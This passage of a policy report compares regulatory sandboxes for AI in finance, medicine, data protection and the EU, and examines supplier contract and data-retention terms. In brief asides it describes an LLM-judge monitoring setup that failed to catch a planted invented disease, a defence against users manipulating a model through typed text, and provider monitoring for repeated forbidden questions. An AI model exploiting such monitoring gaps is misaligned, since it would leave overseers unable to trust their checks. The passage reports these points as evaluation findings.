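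The privacy benefit depends on who the host is. In Hong Kong the records still go to another organisation's centre, Cyberport, so the Sandbox++ terms provide for secure data transfer and encourage institutions to mask customer details or use synthetic records. A bank does avoid sending the records on to the model's developer, provided that no part of its system calls an outside model.

Hong Kong's free GPUs are only for small, temporary trials. A bank that wants to launch its product afterwards must find its own hardware and the staff to run it, while a firm that has built on an API can pay for more requests. The HKMA also found that assembling and cleaning the data for fine-tuning often took at least as much time and money as the tuning itself. A fine-tuned model's knowledge also goes out of date, so the bank has to retrain it or connect it to current documents.

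A host can also become dependent on suppliers. In November 2026 the United States began to require licences for exporting advanced chips to five countries, including Singapore, and for giving them remote access to such chips, according to The Business Times' *Singapore unveils national AI missions for finance amid US chip restrictions* (2026). A regulator in one of these countries that wanted to copy Hong Kong's approach might have trouble obtaining the computing power, even if the weights were free to download.

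The choice of models is also narrower, because a host can run only open-weight models and those whose developers agree to install them. Mythos was in neither group when Bessent and Powell recommended it. Tests on an older open-weight model are easy to repeat, but such a model is a poor substitute when a bank needs to know what the most capable attackers' tools can do to its systems. A fixed copy seems the better choice for drafting suspicious transaction reports, where the Hong Kong bank got its best results from a model it had trained itself.

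## Test programmes in medicine, data protection and other sectors

Regulators outside finance also test products whose makers did not train the underlying model. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, has published a detailed account of testing a National Health Service (NHS) tool that uses Anthropic's Claude. Norway's data protection authority worked with a university that was trying out Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. Utah lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have an AI sandbox.

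None of these authorities seems to have arranged a common model for its participants, as the FCA did.

| Programme | Who supplies the model | Where the product runs | Who evaluates | What the regulator receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Airlock, NHS summarising tool | Anthropic; NHS England chose Claude | NHS data platform | NHS England | Detailed case study, which the MHRA published |
| Norway: Copilot project | Microsoft, as part of Copilot | Microsoft's cloud | The university | The university's report, which fed into the authority's own |
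| Utah: prescription renewals | The agreement does not name a model | Doctronic's web service | Doctronic and its physicians | Monthly reports, harm and complaints, final report |
| EU: national sandboxes | Participant chooses | Varies | Participant, under the authority's supervision | Test results, on which the authority bases an exit report |

### The AI Airlock and a change of model

The MHRA launched the AI Airlock in spring 2024 for AI that counts as a medical device. It accepted five of 40 applicants into the pilot, and four finished, according to its *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report*. The second phase began in April 2025. The MHRA called for applications that June and chose seven of 51 applicants. The *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes three settings for the tests: workshops that work through invented scenarios, a controlled data environment, and the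 place where the product would be used. Even there, the tests stay separate from decisions about patients' care.

One of the seven products was Safe Summarisation, from NHS England, which runs England's health service. It drafts a summary of a patient's hospital stay from the staff's notes. A language model first copies out relevant quotations, and a text-matching step checks them against the notes. In further requests, the model turns the quotations into a summary and lists points for the clinician to check. The clinician accepts the draft, sends it for editing or has a person write a new one.

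NHS England wanted to know how to keep a tool built on a developer's model safe when the developer updated or retired that model. It tested a "predetermined change control plan", in which a device's maker sets out in advance which changes it may make, how it will test each one and which test results would stop a change.

#### Replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4.6

MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) includes NHS England's account. The team first compared the two models on paper, including their training methods, architecture and safety training. It rated most of the differences as low-risk, partly because both models come from the same family. But the newer model refuses requests less often, so it might copy out passages about overdoses or self-harm that the older one had left out, and the team recommended extra tests for these. A customer has to make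 this kind of comparison from outside the developer, presumably using what Anthropic publishes about its models.

The team then ran both versions on two weeks of synthetic notes and compared the scores with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which estimates whether two sets of numbers could plausibly come from the same distribution. The summaries became more complete and concise but less readable, and no other score changed significantly. Sonnet 4.6 tended to put more information into each summary.

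NHS England had decided beforehand that the swap would be successful if no score got significantly worse and both completeness and groundedness (how well the notes support the summary) improved. The swap missed these criteria because readability got worse and groundedness did not improve. Expecting groundedness to improve was probably unrealistic, because the tool already scored the maximum when the team ran the same notes repeatedly. NHS England's conclusion focuses on the monitoring, which did catch the change. That is a fair reading, but strict stopping rules would have blocked this upgrade, or at least sent it to a person for a decision.

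The scores are open to doubt because they came from another language model, used as a judge, that had not yet been calibrated against clinicians. When the team ran the same notes through the whole process 500 times, the completeness scores varied widely, so the reported gain in completeness is weaker evidence than it appears. The team turned instead to 49 questions that it wrote with clinicians, so that clinicians help decide what matters. A model answers each question once from the notes and once from the summary, and software measures how similar the answers are. The plan also allows NHS England to replace the judge, which could change the scores even if the summaries stayed the same.

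#### What else the test found

The instructions also affected the results. Completeness rose when the team told the model that it was a senior consultant, and readability rose when the team told it that it was an administrative assistant with no medical training. Version pinning therefore controls only part of a system's behaviour, since the participant can change the results with a few sentences of instructions.

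Halfway through a four-week period, the team also added an invented disease to the notes to test its monitoring, which did not detect the change. The model inferred enough from the surrounding text to write a normal summary, and the judge had no more information about the disease than the model did. The scores fell only after the team removed symptoms and other context. A bank that uses one language model to check another's fraud assessments could have the same problem with a new kind of scam.

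All of this work used synthetic notes, and NHS England acknowledges that the approach is unproven in live use. Another Airlock product, TORTUS, which drafts notes from recorded consultations, shows why live testing matters. One of its two safety mechanisms removes statements that the consultation does not support, and it cut them from 2.9% to 1.3% of the passages in real notes. The other blocks attempts to manipulate the model through typed text. It worked well in artificial tests but had no significant effect in real use, because users were not trying to manipulate the model.

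#### What finance could take from the Airlock

The MHRA published the participants' case studies, which run to 160 pages, alongside its own conclusions. The case studies show which versions of Claude NHS England compared, how it scored them and where the tests went wrong. The FCA has published much less about what firms did in its sandbox. It could ask firms for similar accounts and let them remove commercial secrets and details that would help criminals.

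Financial firms could also write change plans. A bank in live testing might agree with the FCA to move to a new model only if that model blocks less than a set share of legitimate payments. But such a plan would have less legal effect than in medicine. Many medical devices need a certificate from an Approved Body, an organisation that checks higher-risk devices, and a change plan lets their makers make agreed changes without another assessment. The FCA authorises firms but does not certify each of their AI systems, so a bank's plan would mainly be a condition of the test and evidence of good management.

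The MHRA says the UK's draft provisions for change plans apply only to medical devices that an Approved Body oversees. They would not cover Safe Summarisation, the tool used to test such plans, because NHS England intends to self-certify it as a device in the lowest risk class. According to EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show*, a discharge-summary tool in that class, on the same NHS data platform, was already live at two London trusts in spring 2026. It is unclear whether this is the same product.

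The MHRA paid the research agency Woodnewton to review the Airlock programme. Woodnewton found that participants liked the open discussion but wanted it to lead to clearer guidance. Technical experts thought that testing should last six to 12 months, rather than the roughly five months of the second phase. The MHRA's *AI Airlock* page gives 6 October 2026 as the launch date of the third phase, which has several years of funding and focuses on monitoring devices after they reach the market.

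### Copilot at a Norwegian university

Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority, runs a sandbox that helps organisations apply privacy law to new technology. One participant, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), was deciding whether to switch on Copilot, a finished product from a company that already supplied its office software. The university did not build anything on a model itself. Many banks and insurers will encounter generative AI in the same way. Datatilsynet (2024) starts with the question of what happens when an organisation turns Copilot on.

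A customer can answer part of that question itself by watching how employees use the tool and whether the results help them. According to DataEthics.eu's *Norwegian Report*, NTNU's first conclusion was that Copilot works well for people who already understand their task and is harder for those who do not. Copilot also draws on the documents and emails the user can open, so a customer can look for files that too many employees can open and restrict access to them before it starts using Copilot.

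A customer's tests show much less about the product itself. NTNU's *Pilotere Copilot for Microsoft 365* (2024) describes its findings as a snapshot from a small group of testers over a short period, and notes that the tool is under continuous development. NTNU had no way to keep a fixed copy of Copilot, so another university could follow the same steps a few months later and get different results. Testing as a user also shows little about how Microsoft handles data inside its service. Customers mostly depend on contracts, documentation and the company's answers to questions to learn about this.

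Larger buyers have obtained more from suppliers. SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities, identified four high privacy risks in Copilot in December 2024. It lowered two of them to medium in September 2025, after it and the Dutch government negotiated with Microsoft and the company made changes, according to PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist*. A sandbox can help a customer work out what to ask a supplier for, but bargaining power seems to have mattered more in getting it.

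The paperwork is also long, and it goes out of date. The Danish agency for public finance published a data protection assessment of its use of Copilot in December 2025 and a second version less than three months later. The second version, Økonomistyrelsen's *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026), is 245 pages long. A small financial firm could not produce assessments like this for every AI product it uses, so there is a good case for regulators or trade bodies to share them.

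NTNU published its report in June 2024 and Datatilsynet its own that November. NTNU stressed that its report did not represent the views of Datatilsynet or Microsoft. Separate reports let readers distinguish what the participant observed from what the regulator concluded, and the FCA could easily adopt this practice.

The Norwegian project covers less than a financial regulator needs. A data protection authority checks whether an organisation handles personal data lawfully, and a tool could meet that standard and still give poor pension advice. Data protection law also places some duties directly on companies that process data for others, whereas most financial rules apply to the bank and leave it to manage its suppliers.

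### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic offers an online AI health assistant. Utah allows the company's AI to renew certain prescriptions without a doctor deciding each case, which would otherwise break the state's licensing rules. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, and the service has been available to patients since January 2026. The agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. The full terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

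A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of a medicine that a clinician has prescribed. Doctronic checks a national prescription network for a more recent prescription. Its AI then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms and recent tests, and compares the answers with clinical guidelines. It either sends a renewal to the pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI, or passes the case to a physician. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and the pharmacist can refer a renewal back to a physician.

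The agreement excludes controlled drugs but covers more than 170 medicines. Many are mild, such as vitamins and allergy tablets, but the list also includes blood thinners such as apixaban, for which a mistaken renewal could do serious harm.

#### Human checks

The checks become lighter as the number of patients grows:

- For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
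- For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards.
- After that, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

This is more concrete than anything the FCA has published for a particular firm in live testing, but the samples are small for detecting rare errors. If physicians found no dangerous renewals among the first 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. After 1,250 patients without one, the upper limit would be about 0.24%, or roughly one patient in 400. Both figures assume that the reviewers miss nothing.

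The agreement counts patients across all medicines, so the first 250 might include very few people on blood thinners. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a briefing by the law firm Dinsmore, describes the first stage as 250 renewals for each class of drug. That would be a better design, but the agreement does not provide for it.

Doctronic reports how often its AI and the physicians agree, but its proposal sets no minimum rate for moving to lighter checks. The move depends on the number of patients. The state can demand more information or end the agreement at any time, so it could step in if the AI and the physicians disagreed too often.

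#### Reports, promotion and the missing model

Each month Doctronic tells the state how many requests its AI accepted and refused, how many of those requests physicians reviewed, and how often the physicians agreed with the AI. It also sends a random sample of cases with personal details removed. Doctronic must report complaints and any harm it learns of, and submit a final report within 30 days of the end of the test. Patients can complain directly to the state office, and Doctronic must give them the office's contact details before the process begins.

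Doctronic may not mention the agreement in advertising or to the media without written permission. It also may not sell patients' data or use it for advertising, even in anonymised form. The publicity rule is stricter than the FCA's disclaimer about endorsement, under which calQrisk's chief executive could still present the company's selection as validation.

The agreement does not specify which language model, or which version of it, the service uses. Doctronic's proposal describes a "multi-agent AI system" and calls the model its own, but it is unclear whether another company trained the underlying model. Changes to the proposal need the state's written approval, but replacing the model might not count as a change because the proposal does not identify one. Doctronic could then use one model for the first 1,250 patients and another under the lighter checks that follow. NHS England's experience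 suggests that even an upgrade within the same model family can measurably change the output. Finance regulators that copied Utah's stages could close this gap by requiring firms to report a change of model and repeat some of the checks.

#### The medical board's objection

In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot and said it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter.

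The state refused the next day. It found that the service was "operating safely at the standard of care" and pointed to the physicians' oversight and regular performance reports, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Doctronic produces those reports with contributions from its own physicians, so they could not settle the matter for a sceptical board. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) on whether to require access to patients' existing health records. This concern is reasonable, because a patient may forget a test result or a second medicine.

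The MHRA handled this better because its expert committee brings in other regulators, clinicians and academics while the tests are still under way. A financial regulator could do the same with consumer groups and the data protection authority.

Much of Utah's design would be hard to copy in finance. Doctronic's AI does a task that physicians already do, so each of its decisions can be compared with a physician's. A fraud team can check a blocked payment within days, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a loan was sound, and it never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Most firms in the FCA's programmes also do not need the legal relief that Doctronic received.

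### Sandboxes under the EU's AI Act

Utah's terms come from a contract with one company, whereas the EU has put its framework into law. Under Article 57 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, each member state must have at least one national AI sandbox, alone or jointly with others. The authority and the participant agree a plan for developing and testing a system for a limited time before it goes on the market. The authority must guide and supervise the work, with particular attention to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and can suspend the tests if it cannot control a serious risk.

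At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the activities and results. The participant can use it as evidence that a product complies with the Act, and the bodies that check products must take it into account favourably. Participants remain liable for damage, but authorities may not fine them for breaking the Act if they followed the plan and the guidance in good faith. The authorities also report each year to the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

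Under Article 59, a sandbox participant may reuse personal data collected for another purpose, but only to develop a system that serves a substantial public interest in certain fields, including health, the environment, transport and public services. The data must stay in a separate, protected environment, the work must not lead to decisions that affect the people concerned, and the participant must delete the data afterwards. Private financial services are not on the list, so a bank that wanted to reuse customers' records for a lending model would normally have to rely on ordinary data protection law, even inside the sandbox.

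#### The 2026 amendments

The EU AI Act's original deadline for national sandboxes was 2 August 2026. That year, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus moved it to 2 August 2027, according to Foxxe Labs' *EU AI Act Gets First Major Update*. *The Empty Sandbox*, a July 2026 note from the forecasting company Shaping Tomorrow, implies that only Spain had a working sandbox by then and that the Commission had yet to adopt the common rules for running them. This is thin evidence, but the extension also suggests that many countries were not ready.

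The amendments also allow the AI Office to set up an EU-wide sandbox, with priority for small and medium-sized companies, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The Commission's earlier proposal gave 2028 as the starting date, according to the law firm CMS. It limited the sandbox to systems under Article 75(1) of the Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Article 75(1) mainly concerns cases where one company makes both the general-purpose model and the system that uses it.

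If the final law keeps that limit, the EU-level sandbox would suit a frontier developer testing its own assistant, but not a payments company that builds on Claude. The priority for small companies would also help few of them, because few train a general-purpose model. National authorities would also remain the natural choice for banks, because the AI Office's exclusive powers do not, according to CADE, extend to financial institutions.

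The EU's data protection bodies asked for national data protection authorities to help supervise personal data directly in the EU-level sandbox, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*. Their concern would apply equally to a financial regulator's test programme if participants send personal data to an outside model.

The exit report is the most useful feature the FCA could borrow. Participants in its sandbox currently write their own testing reports. A short document from the regulator, stating which system and model version the firm tested, on what data and with what result, would give a prospective customer much more information than the firm's place in the cohort does. It would not bring the legal benefit that exit reports have in the EU, where high-risk systems must pass a formal assessment before sale, because UK finance has no such assessment for AI.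 The FCA might also hesitate to write a document that firms could show to customers as a form of approval, so it would have to describe failures as plainly as successes.

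## What the access terms say, and where participants' data goes

A participant in the FCA's second cohort depends on three suppliers whose standard terms are public: Anthropic for the model, NVIDIA for computing software and NayaOne for the platform. The FCA may have negotiated different terms for the cohort. According to Charltons Quantum's *United Kingdom*, a legal commentary on the programme, separate terms of use for the sandbox cover data, models and confidentiality, but the FCA does not publish them on its programme page. The standard terms therefore indicate what each supplier normally asks for, and what a participant would probably have to accept if it kept using the product after 31 December 2026, but they do not prove what the participants agreed to.

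### Who holds the account

Most of the rights in Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* belong to the "customer", the organisation that opens the account. A UK customer contracts with Anthropic's Irish company under Irish law, and an arbitrator in Dublin settles disputes. The customer may build Claude into products for its own customers, so under these terms a participant could put Claude inside its prototype as well as use it to write code.

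Anthropic's commercial terms cover the API and Claude for Work, its set of plans for organisations. They also cover Claude Code and Claude Cowork when used through those services. According to Anthropic's index of legal documents, people who use the same tools through a Free, Pro or Max plan accept consumer terms instead. Terms.Law, a website that compares AI companies' contracts, reads the consumer terms as allowing Anthropic to train on chats unless the user opts out. The commercial terms prohibit such training.

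The FCA has not published how participants access Claude. The table shows what would probably follow from each of four possible routes if the standard terms applied.

| Route to Claude | Anthropic's customer | Consequence for the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Its own API or Claude for Work account | Participant | Owns what Claude produces, chooses the settings and can ask for deletion |
| One account for the whole cohort | Probably the FCA or NayaOne | Depends on the account holder for settings, deletion and ownership |
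| Employees' individual Pro or Max plans | Each employee | Consumer terms apply, and each employee controls the training setting |
| Amazon's or Google's cloud | Whoever holds the cloud account | The cloud company hosts the model, and its own policies apply too |

A regulator probably did not choose individual plans. A cohort account would be easiest for the FCA to run and to close at the end, but it would leave participants without their own contract with Anthropic. The account holder would also own the code Claude wrote for participants, unless it passed those rights on. The sandbox's terms of use presumably deal with this, and a participant should check them before building a product on that code.

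Under NayaOne's *Terms of Service* (2026), a firm that uses a supplier's technology through NayaOne's platform is not bound by any licence that the supplier shows it on screen. Anthropic's terms take effect when a customer accepts them or first uses the service. If participants open Claude inside NayaOne's workspace, the two sets of terms conflict, and which terms apply depends on what Anthropic and NayaOne agreed with each other.

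Anthropic adapts its terms for public bodies, but a version for US government buyers, which the reseller Carahsoft distributes, keeps the ban on building competing products. The FCA would probably have found that clause hard to remove.

### The main clauses

#### Price and the end of free use

Customers pay Anthropic's published rates unless the two sides agree otherwise, and Anthropic can change those rates on 30 days' notice. Charltons Quantum reports that participation in the sandbox is free. If that includes Claude, either Anthropic has waived its charges or the FCA or another supplier is paying them. The standard terms have no end date, so a participant with its own account could presumably keep it and start paying in January 2027.

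NVIDIA's *Cloud Agreement* (2025) is more explicit. Customers pay standard charges once a free offer ends or they exceed its limits, and NVIDIA can withdraw a free service at any time for any reason. NVIDIA does not keep customers' data for them to retrieve after termination, so they need their own copies before then. The agreement covers NVIDIA's cloud services, but the cohort's NVIDIA software may come under a different licence.

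#### Model versions and notice

Under the commercial terms, Anthropic must give 30 days' notice to end the whole contract without a reason, and most changes to the terms take effect 30 days after it posts them. The terms have no clause on how long a version of Claude stays available and no notice period for retiring one. Anthropic could therefore keep the contract in force but retire the version a firm had tested, unless another document or a negotiated agreement prevented it.

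New versions came out quickly while the cohort was working. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a list of its most capable models, dates the general-access model Claude Fable 5 to 9 June 2026, Fable 5.1 to 31 August and Fable 5.2 to 9 November, 16 days before the showcase. The list still showed all three as generally available in November. A participant that had started with Fable 5, if the programme offered it, would not have had to switch before presenting its results. One that moved to each new model would have had little time to repeat its tests on Fable 5.2.

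NVIDIA tries to warn paying customers before it discontinues or materially changes a function, but makes no such commitment to users of free services.

#### Permitted uses

Customers must follow Anthropic's usage policy, which has additional requirements for high-risk uses, and must answer reasonable questions about how they use Claude. They have to judge whether Claude's answers suit the task and whether a person should review them. They must also tell users not to rely on Claude's factual statements without checking them.

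In the fraud example, the payments company would give that warning to the employee who decides whether to hold a transfer. A warning does little for an employee who has two minutes per case and sees only Claude's summary, so the company would also need to show them the payment records.

#### Competing products

Customers may not use Claude "to build a competing product or service", and Anthropic gives training a competing AI model as an example. Anthropic does not define "competing". The ban clearly covers a rival general-purpose assistant, but it is less clear whether it covers a small specialist model.

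Suppose the payments company asks Claude to label 10,000 synthetic transfers as suspicious or normal, then trains a small model on the labels. The small model only classifies payments, so it hardly competes with a general assistant. But it could replace Claude in the company's product, and the company might sell it to other firms. The plan is realistic, since a Hong Kong bank trained a small model on examples from a larger one in its regulator's sandbox. The company should ask Anthropic to confirm in writing that this is allowed before it starts.

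NVIDIA's *Software and Model Evaluation License* (2025) goes further and prohibits using the output of the licensed software or models to improve any other AI model, competing or not. The licence covers pre-release products that firms may test for six months, and it is unclear whether it applies to anything in the sandbox.

#### Ownership

Anthropic's customers keep their rights in what they send and own what Claude returns, provided they comply with the terms. Under NVIDIA's evaluation licence, the user owns a modified model but gives NVIDIA a permanent, free licence to sell it or build on it. The user must also delete the modified model when the licence ends, unless NVIDIA allows an archive copy.

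NayaOne's terms assign the rights in work on its platform to the "customer", defined as the institution or partner it provides services to. The FCA bought the platform, so read literally, the terms could give the FCA ownership of what participants make there. Probably nobody intended this, and the same clause lets the parties agree otherwise. The clause also assigns NayaOne's own rights to the user. The FCA could remove the doubt by setting clear ownership terms.

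#### Publishing test results

Anthropic's commercial terms do not ban publishing test results, although they incorporate several other policies and protect the company's confidential information. A participant that found Claude missed one fraud in five could probably report that at the showcase.

A participant would need to be more careful with results about NVIDIA's products. NVIDIA's cloud agreement requires customers to get written permission before giving third parties any benchmark or performance data on the service or on NVIDIA's GPUs. Its evaluation licence has a similar rule for all test results and bans public statements about them. These rules appear to cover a testing report to the FCA as well as a presentation. NVIDIA may well have given permission for the whole programme, since it supports an event where firms present their results. Without that permission, the FCA might hear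 only what participants thought they could safely disclose.

The suppliers' terms also cover publicity. Anthropic may name its customers publicly unless they opt out, and customers must consider in good faith any request for a quotation or joint marketing. NVIDIA's customers may not imply that it endorses a product they made with its cloud service.

#### Suspension

Anthropic may suspend a customer for a suspected breach of its rules or an attack on its service. It may also suspend a customer if the law prohibits providing the service, if one of its own suppliers cuts it off, or if serving the customer would become materially more expensive. It will try to give written notice and restore access, but accepts no liability for the consequences of a suspension.

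A suspension in the sandbox would delay a participant's development by some days. In live testing, it could hold up flagged transfers and keep customers from their money. A firm in live testing needs a fallback, such as returning all cases to employees, and enough trained staff to handle them. The cost of moving permanently to another supplier is a larger problem.

#### Liability

The commercial terms limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and neither side can claim for lost profits. A firm that had paid $5,000 could recover at most $5,000, even if Claude's errors had cost it $500,000. Where the law permits such a limit, a participant that had paid no fees could recover nothing. For trial or preview services, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* set the limit at $1,000 or the fees paid, whichever is lower.

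The main exception to the liability cap concerns intellectual property. Anthropic defends customers against claims that Claude's output infringes someone's rights, but only for a customer's "paid use". Participants with free access would therefore lose the most valuable protection in the contract. They would still have to defend Anthropic against claims over the data they submit, and the cap does not apply to that obligation.

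The other suppliers offer free users little more. In an earlier version of its cloud agreement, NVIDIA capped its liability at $100 or a year's payments, whichever was higher, and offered no protection against infringement claims over free services. NayaOne bases its cap on what the user has paid.

These limits do little harm while a prototype uses artificial records, but they would matter far more if a firm used the same free account in a live test. A firm can avoid that by moving to a paid contract before it uses any customer's data.

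#### Audits

Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), which forms part of the commercial contract, lets customers request the reports of the company's annual external audits. Customers can also audit Anthropic's controls themselves or send an auditor, normally no more than once a year and at their own expense, after agreeing the scope and dates with the company.

The audit covers data protection and security, so a bank could use it to check who has access to its records, but not how Claude was trained or how often it misjudges payments. Anthropic allows a further audit within the year if there are signs of a breach or a data protection authority requires one. The FCA is not a data protection authority, so a demand from it would not meet the second condition, though it has separate powers to obtain information. Large banks can often negotiate wider audit rights, but a start-up in the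 sandbox would probably get the standard ones.

### One request from the fraud-detection assistant

Suppose the payments company's assistant has moved into live testing and receives a flagged transfer of £4,000 to a new payee. The company's software assembles a request containing the company's instructions on how to judge transfers, details of this one, and the customer's last 50 payments. The software can replace the customer's name and account number with a code before sending the request, but the payments may still identify the person, because few people share the same rent, employer and gym.

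The request travels over an encrypted connection, and once Claude has answered, the provider has both the request and the reply.

#### What the provider keeps

Anthropic keeps requests and replies for at least 30 days by default for its most capable models, which it calls "covered models", both on its own service and through cloud partners. Covered models include Fable 5 and its successors. For other models, retention depends on the customer's existing agreement and settings. In a live test on a covered model, with 200 flagged transfers a day and 50 past payments in each request, the logs would hold about 300,000 payment records at any one time, counting repeats.

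Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the records stay in Amazon's or Google's cloud if the customer reaches Claude through that company's platform. Anthropic's service terms still allow it to carry out safety reviews on those records. For models that are not covered, hosting by Amazon or Google does not give Anthropic access to a customer's requests or replies.

#### Who reads it

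Anthropic keeps the stored material because some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as hundreds of versions of a forbidden question sent in the hope that one will work. Automated systems check the material for misuse. By default, no employee can read the conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled process, for instance after the software flags something, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access.

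A team testing a fraud detector writes fake scam messages, imitates stolen identities and asks how criminals would evade it. Anthropic lists fraud among the abuses it looks for, so its monitoring software might flag legitimate test material, and a reviewer might then read it. A participant could reduce the risk by telling Anthropic about the project beforehand and keeping such tests in a workspace separate from live customer records.

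#### Whether it trains a model, and when it disappears

Anthropic may not train models on what commercial customers send or receive, but under its service terms, customers that switch on "Development Partner Mode" allow training on the data they submit. If the FCA or NayaOne held one account for the cohort, participants would depend on that organisation to leave the setting off. Anthropic may also use any feedback customers give about the service, so a firm that reports a mistake by Claude should leave real payments out of its example.

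Anthropic automatically deletes a covered model's records after 30 days. It keeps them longer if its software flagged them, if they are part of a safety investigation or if the law requires it. It gives no maximum period for flagged material. When the contract ends, Anthropic deletes remaining customer data within 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties, disputes and action against harmful use.

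Other copies remain after the provider deletes its own. The payments company will probably keep each request and reply as evidence of why it held a transfer, and must set its own deletion date for those records.

#### Zero retention and the September reversal

Some organisations had "zero data retention" agreements, under which Anthropic did not store their requests. The 30-day rule overrode those agreements when Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that many organisations in regulated industries found the models hard to use on those terms, and that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of them. Anthropic changed the policy in September after discussions with more than 100 business customers.

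Its replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, will let a customer keep the monitoring records in its own cloud storage. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, eligible customers can use Anthropic's latest generally available models with zero retention for their own internal applications, though Anthropic can withdraw this arrangement. The fraud assistant would probably qualify because only employees use it, but a chatbot for the company's customers might not.

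Customer-held storage would make it easier for a bank to show where its records are and who can open them. Monitoring software still has to read the content to find misuse, so the bank would need to know what that software sends to Anthropic. Willing reports that OpenAI announced a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August.

### A coding agent with access to a folder

The fraud assistant's developers might use Claude Code to write it. They give the agent a folder and a task, such as adding a check for repeated transfers. The agent opens files that look relevant, edits them, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again. It sends whatever it reads to the model, and a single task can involve dozens of requests.

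Much more can leave the firm this way. In the fraud assistant, a developer decides once which fields go into each request. A coding agent chooses files as it works. A folder might contain:

- the source code, including parts that have nothing to do with the task
- configuration files with passwords or keys to other systems
- error logs that contain real account numbers
- a spreadsheet of real transactions that someone saved for testing two years ago
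- software from another supplier that the firm has agreed to keep confidential.

The last item could also break the contract with Anthropic, because customers warrant that they have the right to submit everything they send.

The same rules on training and human review apply to the agent under the commercial terms. Retention depends on how the firm signs in, according to Anthropic:

- Through the API, Claude Code follows the settings of the workspace it runs in.
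- Through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Agent Platform, it follows the firm's cloud settings, and the records stay there.
- Claude Cowork, when a firm uses it through Claude for Enterprise, already has standard retention.

*Zero Data Retention for Claude and Anthropic*, a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, warns that the API, Claude Enterprise and Cowork do not inherit retention settings from one another. A participant that uses the API in its prototype, Claude Code for development and Cowork for documents may need to check three settings. If it negotiated zero retention for one, it could easily assume that the others were covered.

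The strongest protection is to limit what the agent can open. If Claude Code runs inside NayaOne's closed workspace, it can reach only the shared datasets and what the participant has uploaded there. On a developer's laptop, it might reach years of unrelated work. The FCA could tell participants which arrangement applies and ask them to remove passwords and real records from project folders before they start.

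### What synthetic data protects

Synthetic data protects the people whose records would otherwise be in the tests, because a breach would expose only artificial payments. The protection is weaker if the generator has copied unusual cases too closely. If one real customer sent £73,000 to a boatyard every March, an artificial record with the same amount, date and payee might reveal that person to anyone who knew them. In a report on synthetic data for detecting money laundering, the FCA (2026) treats privacy protection as part of the method of generating the data. A member of staff at the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, commented on the work.

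Participants may also have real data in the sandbox. The FCA offers "curated" as well as synthetic datasets. Charltons Quantum reports that firms may bring their own data and models, subject to the sandbox's terms, which may restrict personal data.

Artificial records also don't protect the firm's own secrets. The fraud assistant's instructions might be to hold first payments above £2,000 to accounts less than a month old. A criminal who saw that rule would send £1,900 to avoid the hold. The source code contains the same rules, and test cases show which frauds the firm has trouble detecting. A rival who saw this material would learn how the product works.

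Anthropic treats the requests and replies as the customer's confidential information and may share them only with people who need them and have a duty to protect them. Usage patterns are less clearly protected. The number of requests, their timing and the choice of model can reveal that a firm is close to launch or has abandoned a project. These details are not "inputs" or "outputs", so the ban on training does not clearly cover them, though the general confidentiality clause might.

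NVIDIA's cloud agreement also lets it collect logs, settings, lists of installed applications and performance data, partly to improve its service. NayaOne may use aggregated data from its platform to develop its products, and may give the results to others once it has anonymised users' data. Anonymity is hard to achieve in a cohort of 21, where a statistic about "a debt charity in the programme" would identify the Money Advice Trust.

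### Who is controller and who is processor

UK data protection law divides responsibility between controllers and processors. A controller decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and must follow its instructions. The controller has most of the duties towards the people concerned, including telling them how it uses their data and having a lawful reason for using it.

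Anthropic's addendum makes the customer the controller and Anthropic the processor. The payments company is therefore responsible to the person whose transfer it sends to Claude. Anthropic must help the company respond when people ask to see or delete their data, and must tell it about any security breach within 48 hours. If the breach is likely to put people at risk, the company must normally notify the ICO within 72 hours of learning of it.

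Anthropic can add subcontractors that handle personal data. It notifies customers, and a customer that does not object within 15 days has accepted. A small participant may not have anyone to read those notices during a five-month test.

The addendum also lists "none" for the special categories of personal data, such as data on health or religion, that Anthropic will process. Payment records can reveal such data through transfers to clinics, trade unions and churches. A firm that sends full payment histories should remove those entries or agree different wording with Anthropic.

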